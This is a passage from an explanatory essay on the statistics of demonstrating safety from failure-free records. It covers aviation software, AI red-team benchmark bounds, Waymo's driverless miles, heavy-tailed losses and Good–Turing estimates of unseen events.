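Aviation has the most demanding failure-rate targets. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would need about 342 years.

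In 1993 two papers argued that there was no way around this problem. Butler and Finelli considered the most popular proposal, having separate teams write several versions of a program so that if one fails, another still works. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version to that standard takes about 34 years, or a few weeks with several hundred copies. But the ten-billion-hour figure depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking for joint failures at such low rates takes as many hours as testing the whole system. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson had also given reason to doubt independence, since 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

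Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence, including the trend in failures as programmers fix bugs, the structure of the system and the quality of the engineering. They concluded that combining these can demonstrate higher reliability, but that no method then available could validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

Levy and Perl draw a more hopeful lesson from aviation. They report that no commercial aircraft crash has been blamed on a failure of software certified under the industry's standard, and they take this as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for complex systems. The record is impressive, but it doesn't prove this. The industry can set a threshold of one in a billion, but according to the 1993 papers, it can't measure before release whether software meets it. The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the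 two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. A passenger would surely count that as a failure, although the software was following its specification.

### Clean results on AI safety benchmarks

AI companies test language models for dangerous behaviour with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the mathematics of clean records to eight such benchmarks. One widely used benchmark, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it gives a bound of 0.14%.

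Kaur then asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses, one that the model's harm rate is p and the other that it is half of p. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate. The ratio of the two chances is the factor by which the result should shift the odds in favour of the lower rate. For 520 prompts:

| Higher harm rate, p | Chance that 520 prompts are all clean at rate p | Shift in the odds towards half that rate |
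|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14-fold |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3-fold |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03-fold |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003-fold |

A clean benchmark is strong evidence about common harms. For a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, 138 clean prompts double the odds and 458 raise them tenfold, so a list the size of AdvBench is adequate. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, a clean result on the same list barely changes the odds. A larger list helps only in proportion to its size. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000 answers.

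The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If a regulator thinks the two rates are equally likely, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, a clean result has to shift the odds a hundredfold to justify release. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that has something to gain if customers lose faith in cheap benchmarks, but the main figures are correct and can be checked with a calculator. The choice to compare a harm rate p with half that rate is arbitrary, but it doesn't matter much. Comparing p with zero instead only doubles the number of bits of evidence from each clean prompt (each bit doubles the odds), so testing for rare harms would still take too many prompts to be practical.

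Two of the paper's summaries are less reliable. Kaur writes that benchmarks fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare harms. For a harm rate of one in 100,000, keeping the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% takes about 300,000 prompts, which is nearly 600 times the size of AdvBench but only 143 times the size of the largest suite. Kaur also presents it as a surprise that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result outweighs a single observed harm. But in this comparison, both results are evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520, and one with half that rate should produce two or three, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this in the paper, but not in the abstract.

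A single harmful answer can show that a model is able to produce it. If an expert gets instructions for a dangerous pathogen from a model and can do it again, earlier clean results are no longer evidence that the model can't provide them.

Kaur is more optimistic about skilled attackers who adapt their approach as they go. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, its failure shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift them as far. This part of the argument suits a security company best and has the least evidence behind it. Kaur made up the 90% and the 10% to illustrate the formula, and says that laboratories almost never report such rates for their own campaigns. The hundred prompts an expert tries during a campaign also count as only one trial, because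 each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem, since their writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. This raises the bound from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of cases tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the proportions found in Germany, it is 90.7%. Likewise, a bound on the failure rate from a benchmark run with no failures applies to the benchmark's mix of prompts, which nobody chose to match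 what users will type.

### Driving 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a clean record that would take too long to collect. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes their result that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

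That seemed hopeless in 2016. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. This was clearly right for deaths, because 10 million miles without a death give an upper bound on the death rate that is 27 times the human rate.

The test also often fails cars that are safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement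 of 20%, but says the approximation behind it is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

Driverless Future, a commentator's website, objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. There are about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so this correction raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles but doesn't change the argument.

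A more serious objection is that RAND treats the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list message, comes from a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues. They ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Conservative Bayesian inference can answer this. Suppose the engineers have confidence θ that their car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver. In the worst prior that agrees with this, the car is either exactly ten times as safe, with probability θ, or very slightly worse than a human. After n miles without a death, the odds that it is worse are

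((1 − θ)/θ) × exp(−(b − ε)n),

where b is the human death rate per mile and ε is a tenth of it. For 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver, these odds have to fall to 1 in 19. If θ is 90%, that takes about 76 million miles. If θ is 50%, it takes 300 million, and if θ is 10%, it takes 524 million. Good engineering evidence can thus cut RAND's distance by nearly three-quarters, but engineers with little to show need more miles than RAND asked for.

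### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its fleet had been adding around 50 million miles every three months, so it must have passed RAND's 275 million miles within weeks.

Some crashes during those miles were fatal. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area reported it as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. A third death came in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures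 cover. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo, which had already slowed to 5 miles per hour.

The published total for the 271.3 million miles is therefore at least two fatal crashes. Waymo's data suggest it isn't much higher. The company doesn't report deaths separately, but it says it had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. Those numbers imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Unless Waymo failed to obtain a police report for some crash, the data can't include more than three fatal crashes.

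At the human rate that RAND used, we would expect about three deaths over the same distance. The difference between two deaths and three is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. The 95% upper bound on their death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate, but two deaths would also be unsurprising if the cars were several times safer than people. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

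The Waymo does not appear to have caused any of these crashes. But they can be left out only if similar crashes are also removed from the human rate of 1.09, which includes deaths that the surviving driver did nothing to cause. Leaving them out would give Waymo a clean record, though its 271.3 million miles would still fall just short of RAND's target. Another flaw in the comparison is that RAND's rate covers the whole country, including rural highways, while Waymo compares itself with drivers on surface streets in its own cities. RAND also divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. Because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, and each counts as having been in a crash, a single fleet will look worse than it should against that rate.

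The evidence on injuries is far stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes where more than 1,000 would be expected, a reduction of 82%. With so many crashes, chance could move this figure by only about three percentage points either way. As with Kaur's benchmarks, even a low count is strong evidence when many events were expected. Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where 58 were expected, and the 95% upper bound of about eight is still 87% below that.

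This is a company's account of its own product, but outside evidence supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers first had to clean up the data, because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while self-driving companies had to report even minor ones until a rule change in 2025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. This reduction is smaller than the company's because the study also counts minor crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and in only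 one had a moving Waymo run into someone in circumstances where it might plausibly share the blame.

All of these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one system, but Waymo's software changed along the way. Waymo pools the miles from every version and explains that splitting them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. If every update made the cars safer, pooling would understate how safe they are now. But an update can also introduce a new fault, which miles driven before it cannot reveal. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, so more than half of its total comes from the nine months after that. Waymo (2026) put the total through March 2026 at more than 220 million. Even if one version of the software had driven all of the roughly 50 million miles since then without a death, the rule of three would still allow a death rate more than five times the human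 one.

Waymo's routes changed too. It added Atlanta to its analysis in 2026, its figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. In October 2025, when Waymo was testing freeway driving with some of its cars, a routing error sent a car not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles avoided it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Both passengers complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital, so the crash does not change the count of deaths. The more than 100 million miles driven on surface streets had provided no data on how often a car would stop just past a freeway entrance ramp.

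## What if a few losses are enormous?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a system fails, but not on how much harm each failure does. Two systems that each fail once in a million decisions have very different true risks if one system's failures do far more harm. When losses vary widely, the builders have to estimate the average loss, and a few enormous losses can make up most of it.

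### The Pareto distribution

Insurers have modelled large losses with the Pareto distribution since the 1920s, according to *Pareto models for risk management* (2019). Under this distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^a for every x above L,

where L is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. Doubling x always divides the chance by the same number, 2^a, whether x is ten or ten million. A normal distribution behaves very differently. Going from two standard deviations above the mean to four divides the chance by about 700, and going from four to eight divides it by about 50 billion.

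The tail index a determines whether the mean and variance are finite. When a is above 2, both are finite. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean is still finite, at aL/(a − 1), but the variance is infinite. When a is 1 or less, both are infinite. An index of about 1.16 corresponds to the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the cases cause four-fifths of the total loss.

### How slowly the average settles

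The largest of n Pareto losses is usually around L × n^(1/a), the size that one loss in n exceeds. When a is between 1 and 2, this loss is big enough to determine the error of the average, so the error shrinks roughly as the loss divided by n, or n^(−(1 − 1/a)). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(a/(a − 1)) times the data, compared with four times under a normal distribution, where the error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

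| Tail index | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Losses below the true mean | Large samples with an average below the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4 times | 100 times | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 81% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 87% | 80% |
| 1.16 | about 150 times | 18 million times | 90% | 86% |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times | 93% | 91% |

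The last column shows that the average usually comes out too low. It is still unbiased, but builders with only one sample will probably get an average that is too low. Even as the sample grows, the proportion of averages that are too low approaches 1/a rather than one half.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, splits the true mean into a part from losses up to the largest in the sample and a hidden part from larger losses. When a is 1.16, the hidden part averages about 36% of the mean after 1,000 losses and 14% after a million. Taleb compares people who ignore the hidden part to engineers who build a levee for the worst flood on record, even though that flood must have exceeded an earlier record.

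### Telling whether the tail is heavy

A single observation can rule out a normal distribution. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed, and Taleb reports that at least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning a loss of ten standard deviations. A move that large in one direction has a chance of about one in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but one in 203 under a heavy-tailed alternative with a tail index of 2. Even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should have abandoned it after such a loss, because the odds shift toward the alternative by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

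A record of only small losses, however, doesn't clearly rule out a heavy tail. Heavy-tailed losses are small most of the time, so either distribution would typically produce such a record. Builders who have seen only small losses therefore can't tell from them which row of the table applies.

### Taleb's kappa

The tail index describes what happens far out in the tail and in very large samples. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure for samples of ordinary size, which also works for distributions that aren't Pareto. Let M(n) be the expected distance between the sum of n losses and its expected value, ignoring the sign. Kappa (κ) is the number that satisfies

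M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as the square root of n and κ is 0. If κ is close to 1, the sum's error grows almost as fast as the sample, so averaging more observations hardly reduces the error. Taleb treats any value above 0.15 as a warning that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable. The S&P 500 has a κ of around 0.2, and single shares have values between 0.3 and 0.7. A finite variance doesn't guarantee that such confidence intervals are reliable. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 has a finite variance, but its κ over 100 observations is still 0.28.

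Taleb also uses κ to calculate how many observations give the same accuracy as 30 from a normal distribution. The paper gives 120 for a Student distribution with a tail index of 3, 543 for a Pareto distribution with the same index, and more than a billion for the 80/20 distribution. These figures are too high. The error of an average is M(n)/n, which shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)) by the definition of κ. Matching 30 normal observations therefore takes 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)) observations, but the paper uses 30^(1/(1 − κ)). The corrected formula gives about 45 for the Student distribution and 60 for the Pareto, and the paper's exact expression for M(n) in the Student case gives 44.

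For the 80/20 distribution, the corrected answer is a few hundred thousand. That is still a huge amount of data to need in place of 30 observations, so Taleb's main point holds.

The 2020 book also includes figures that don't depend on this formula. For stable distributions, the shapes that sums of heavy-tailed losses approach, it gives 737 observations at a tail index of 1.5, 1.88 million at 1.25 and about 100 billion for the 80/20 case. All the distributions have the same scale parameter, so the heavier-tailed ones start with a larger average deviation, which accounts for part of the difference between the figures.

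### Estimating the tail instead of the average

Taleb proposes estimating the tail index from the whole sample and putting it into the formula aL/(a − 1). This "plug-in" estimate can be much more accurate than the ordinary average. With 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with a = 1.16, the average is typically wrong by about half of the true mean, while the plug-in estimate has a standard error of about a fifth of the true mean.

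This requires the losses to follow the Pareto formula. *Pareto models for risk management* warns that in practice they do so only very far into the tail, say in the top 0.1%. A test of 100,000 decisions then leaves about 100 losses for estimating a. If the true value of a is 1.16, the estimate from 100 losses has about a 6% chance of being 1 or less, which makes the estimated mean infinite.

An infinite mean isn't always an estimation error. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) says researchers have fitted such models to data including large financial losses and deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics, but adds that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from one. If a loss has an infinite mean, averaging makes matters worse. At a tail index of 0.5, the average of 100 losses is typically nearly a hundred times as large as a single loss. Common safeguards fail too.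 Banking regulators set the capital a bank must hold using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that this figure may be infinite.

### The shadow mean

No war can kill more people than are alive, so the expected number of deaths in a war must be finite. Yet historical death tolls vary so widely that the data look like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a way to estimate the mean of such losses. It starts by replacing each loss Y with

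Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the largest possible loss. For losses far below H, Z is almost the same as Y, but Z has no upper limit. One can then fit a power-law tail to Z, using extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima), convert the result back to Y and calculate its mean. They call this the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to armed conflicts, taking the world's population as H. With past casualties rescaled to today's population, Taleb's book gives a tail index of about 0.53. For conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths on that scale, the sample mean is 11.2 million deaths and the shadow mean is 41.1 million. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) does the same for pandemics. For those with more than 200,000 deaths, the sample mean is 13.9 million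 and the shadow mean is 20.1 million. The tail index for pandemics also stayed below 1 when the researchers used a random half of the 60 largest.

These are extrapolations, and the book describes the true mean for wars as "highly stochastic". They assume that one power law holds from the wars on record up to the death of everyone on Earth, which nobody can check. They also depend on the limit H. With a tail index of 0.53, the mean grows roughly as H^0.47, so a limit ten times as high would triple it. The ordinary average also makes a strong assumption, since it gives no weight to a war worse than the worst so far, and that seems harder to defend than assuming a single power law.

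### A theorem against upper bounds

The shadow mean depends on assumptions about the tail. In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that without such assumptions, no method can calculate from the data alone a useful interval that contains the true mean with 95% probability, whatever the distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

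Suppose a method works for every distribution with a finite mean. Take any distribution P, with mean m, and any larger number y. Now build a second distribution P′. With probability 1 − ε it produces an ordinary loss from P, and with a tiny probability ε it produces one remote loss of size m + (y − m)/ε. The mean of P′ is

(1 − ε)m + ε(m + (y − m)/ε) = y.

With a probability of at least 1 − nε, a sample of n cases from P′ doesn't include the remote loss and looks exactly like a sample from P. Since the method works for P′, its interval must contain y at least 95% of the time under P′, and therefore at least 95% − nε of the time under P. We can make ε as small as we like, so the interval must contain y at least 95% of the time under P, even though the mean of P is m. The same holds for every other number above m, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

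In the catastrophe example, the builders see 100,000 decisions with an average loss of 0.01. If each decision also carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of one trillion, the true risk rises from 0.01 to about 1,000, but there is a 99.99% chance that the test looks exactly the same.

Assuming a Pareto distribution doesn't solve the problem if the tail index could be anything above 1. As the index approaches 1, the mean grows without limit, but the fit to the data gets only moderately worse. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) proves a similar result for expected shortfall. If the builders assume only that the mean is finite, the worst-case value is infinite at every sample size, unless they limit the range of models themselves.

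### Lower bounds are still possible

The proof changes the mean by adding a remote loss. If losses can't be negative, a remote loss can only raise the mean, so the argument rules out upper bounds on the mean but not lower ones. A few large losses are still evidence that the mean is high. For example, if the true mean is 1 and no loss is negative, the chance of a loss above 100 is at most 1%.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple lower bound for computer simulations. It sets a small share of the largest results to zero, then averages all the results, including the zeros. The share depends only on the sample size and the confidence level, and is about 0.43% for 100,000 decisions at 95% confidence. The bound is always valid, but it's far too cautious for rare catastrophes. In the catastrophe example,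 it is 0.00996 whether the sample contains no catastrophe or one, and catastrophes wouldn't begin to affect it until the builders had tested nearly two trillion decisions.

Their paper also measures how often the usual interval fails because the sample missed a rare event. In one model, each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large reward. Supposed 95% intervals, each computed from 500 runs, contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

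*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) gives better lower bounds, one of which can be understood as a bet. To test whether the true mean is at most μ, a gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1 − t + tX/μ after each loss X, where t is the fraction staked. If the mean is at most μ, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%. Zhu and Duchi prove that the 5% limit on the final result holds even if the gambler chooses the best t after seeing the data.

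If one of the 100,000 decisions is a catastrophe, this test gives a lower bound of about 0.2. That is a fifth of the true risk of 1.01, but twenty times what the builders would have estimated from ordinary mistakes alone. If there is no catastrophe, the bound is 0.01. So methods of this kind can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhu and Duchi say that a credible upper limit on the observations or their variance may be unavailable for very skewed data, such as insurance losses and medical costs.

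### Estimators that resist extreme values

Statisticians have found better ways to estimate a mean than taking the average. One is median-of-means, which *ℓ₁-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) traces to work by Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983. It divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. An enormous loss can distort the average of its group, but the median goes badly wrong only if about half of the group averages do. Olivier Catoni's 2012 estimator gives observations less influence the further they are from the centre. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys both methods, along with averages that trim the extremes.

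If the standard deviation σ is finite, the error of these estimators exceeds a constant times σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For the ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality gives only σ√(1/(δn)). When δ is one in a million, √(ln(1/δ)) is about 3.7 and √(1/δ) is 1,000, so the improvement is large for anyone who needs to be almost certain. These estimators help less when the variance is infinite, because the error still shrinks at the slow rates in the table above.

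The catastrophe example has a finite variance, so the median-of-means guarantee applies to it. Suppose the builders divide the 100,000 decisions into 20 groups of 5,000. At most one or two groups are likely to contain a catastrophe, so the median of the group averages is 0.01 practically every time. The ordinary average would at least have jumped to 10.01 after a catastrophe. The median's error of 1 is still well within the guarantee, because σ is 1,000 and σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) is about 5.5 at 95% confidence.

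Taleb attacks robust statistics for this reason, arguing that a measure may fail to react to an extreme event because the measure is uninformative. This is unfair as a criticism of the mathematics, since the estimators converge to the true mean with enough data. But a builder who reports the estimate without σ would mislead people, and σ is hard to find. In the catastrophe example, the σ estimated from the sample is usually zero. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) points out that Catoni's estimator similarly has a setting that is awkward to choose when the variance is unknown.

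### The variance gap

Good estimators exist for every distribution with a finite variance, but Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out a confidence interval that works for all of them. In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) identify a quantity that separates the distributions that allow good confidence intervals from those that don't.

They call it α, and it is roughly the share of the variance that comes from moderate observations, of a size that the sample can be expected to include. The best possible interval has a length proportional to

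σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)),

so a sample of n cases is worth only nα, which they call the effective sample size. Their method estimates σ from the data, but the builders have to supply a lower limit for α. The data can't replace this assumption. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval that is safe for distributions with a low α has to stay long even when the data come from an easier one. In their simulations, the new intervals kept the promised coverage on skewed and heavy-tailed data where other methods failed.

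A low α means a "variance gap", in which most observations are moderate and most of the variance comes from a few extreme ones. Hammouda and colleagues give an example in which about 1.5% of a population is extreme and the sample has 200 cases. The sample should contain three extreme cases, but there is a 5% chance that it contains none (the rule of three again). They point out that extreme cases belong to the population, so an analyst who deletes them as outliers changes the quantity being estimated.

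In the catastrophe example, their definition gives an α of one in a million at 100,000 decisions and an effective sample size of 0.1, the same as the expected number of catastrophes. The effective sample size stays below 3 until the builders have tested about three million decisions, when they can expect three catastrophes. At that point α jumps to almost 1, and nearly every decision counts toward the effective sample size.

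### Are real losses bounded?

An engineer might object that none of this matters because real losses always have a maximum. Taleb agrees that they do. He notes that an earthquake's energy limits its damage, the size of the planet limits environmental harm, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. With a known maximum B, the mean is finite and Hoeffding's inequality applies, so Bahadur and Savage's theorem no longer applies.

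However, bankruptcy limits a company's own loss but not the harm to other people. Losses that are capped individually can also add up. Taleb notes that reinsurance contracts nearly always limit each claim, but that a reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk.

Knowing the maximum loss, B, also helps little when B is very large. After n decisions without any loss, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the chance of a loss, so the upper bound on the true risk is 3B/n. Suppose the builders can't rule out a disaster that kills everyone alive, which makes B about 8 billion deaths. After a billion decisions without a death, the upper bound is 24 deaths per decision. Reducing it to one death per million decisions would take 24 quadrillion decisions. No other method could give a much lower bound, because a system that killed everyone with a probability of 3/n per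 decision would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths in n decisions.

The maximum is useful when it is close to the ordinary losses. If the worst a spam filter could do were to let through an advertisement, B would be 1 unit, and 10,000 messages without an error would put the true risk below 0.0003.

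## Can the probability of the unseen be estimated?

When the largest possible loss is unknown or enormous, data alone can't give a useful upper bound on the true risk. They are much more useful for the narrower problem of estimating the probability that the next case will be of a kind that doesn't appear in the sample.

### The missing mass

Suppose the operators of a delivery robot log the situations it meets and sort them into kinds, such as "dog on the pavement" or "kerb under repair". Each kind x has an unknown probability p(x). The missing mass after n situations is the total probability of all the kinds that aren't in the log:

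Mₙ = the sum of p(x) over every kind x that has not yet appeared.

Observed frequencies can't be used to estimate the probability of the unseen, because every unseen kind has an observed frequency of zero. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented a better estimate during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and n is the number of observations.

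To see why it works, we can set aside one logged situation and treat it as the next one to arrive. It would be new only if its kind appears exactly once in the full log. If we do this with each of the n situations in turn, the share that would have been new is f₁/n.

The algebra agrees. A kind with probability p appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so

E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = E[Mₙ₋₁].

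The second equality holds because a kind with probability p is absent from n − 1 cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and when absent it adds p to the missing mass. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log of n − 1 cases. For the full log of n cases, it is slightly too high on average, by at most about 0.37/n.

If the robot has logged 1,000 situations and 60 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 60/1,000, or 6%, so about one in 17 new situations should be of a kind the robot has not met. The operators can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist, but they need i.i.d. situations and a rule for deciding when two situations are of the same kind.

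### Small absolute errors and large relative ones

In absolute terms the estimate is very good. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that its mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n, whatever the distribution. For 1,000 situations, that makes the typical error 2.5 percentage points at worst, and it is often smaller. If 30 kinds in the robot's log appear exactly twice, Skorski's formula gives a typical error of about 1.1 points around the estimate of 6%. No estimator can guarantee a much smaller error than the 2.5 points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that none can guarantee a mean squared error below about 1/(4n), which means a typical error of 1.6 points for 1,000 situations.

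An error of one percentage point matters little when the missing mass is 6% but a great deal when it is one in a million. The catastrophe example can be reduced to two kinds of decision, ordinary and catastrophic. A test of 100,000 decisions usually contains no catastrophe. No kind then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, while the missing mass is one in a million. If one catastrophe occurs, the estimate is one in 100,000, although both kinds have now been seen and the missing mass is zero. Both errors are tiny in absolute terms, but the unseen catastrophe in the first case accounts for nearly all of the true risk.

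For rare events, it therefore makes more sense to aim for a small relative error, with the ratio of the estimate to the missing mass close to 1. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) calls this "a much more reasonable notion", and notes that the Good–Turing estimator doesn't achieve it for every distribution.

### No estimator works for every distribution

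*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can avoid the failure of Good–Turing. For any estimator, there is a distribution under which its relative error does not converge to zero, however much data it gets.

The proof constructs two distributions that can easily produce the same sample but have different missing masses. The first kind has probability 1/2, and all the others come in pairs with combined probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Within each pair, one kind gets three-quarters of the probability and the other gets one quarter. The estimator may use all of this information except which kind in each pair is more probable.

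Consider the tenth pair, whose joint probability is 1/2,048, and a sample of 6,656 cases. Two distributions agree on everything before this pair and disagree about which of its members is larger. Suppose the sample contains every earlier kind and the first member of the tenth pair, and nothing else. The missing kinds are then the second member and all the later pairs, which together have a probability of another 1/2,048. The missing mass is

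(3/4 + 1)/2,048 = 7/8,192 if the second member is the larger one, and

(1/4 + 1)/2,048 = 5/8,192 if it is the smaller one.

The ratio of the two values is 7/5. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is off by at least a sixth in at least one of them.

Such samples are not vanishingly rare. Mossel and Ohannessian draw from the two distributions side by side and make the draws agree as often as the probabilities allow. Both distributions then produce the same such sample with a probability above 2 in 10,000. This holds for every pair of distributions, provided that the sample size doubles from one pair to the next. So for each pair, at least one of the two arrangements makes the estimator fail with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Choosing that arrangement for every pair gives a single distribution on which this chance of failure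 persists however large the sample grows.

Failures once in 10,000 samples are rare, but the theorem shows that they don't become rarer as data accumulate. Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to find better constants. Good–Turing does far worse on an ordinary geometric distribution, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average number of kinds that appear exactly once stays at about 1.4, however large the sample, and roughly 19% of samples have none, which makes the estimate zero.

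We can avoid the theorem's conclusion by making further assumptions. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that if we know the probabilities form a geometric series and need only the ratio between terms, we can estimate that ratio from the common kinds and extrapolate to the missing ones. The estimate then depends on whether the series continues in the same way beyond the data, much as the shadow mean depends on a power law that nobody can check. Mossel and Ohannessian also sketch a proof that the same impossibility holds for the probability that the next loss will exceed the largest so far.

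### Why a heavy tail helps here

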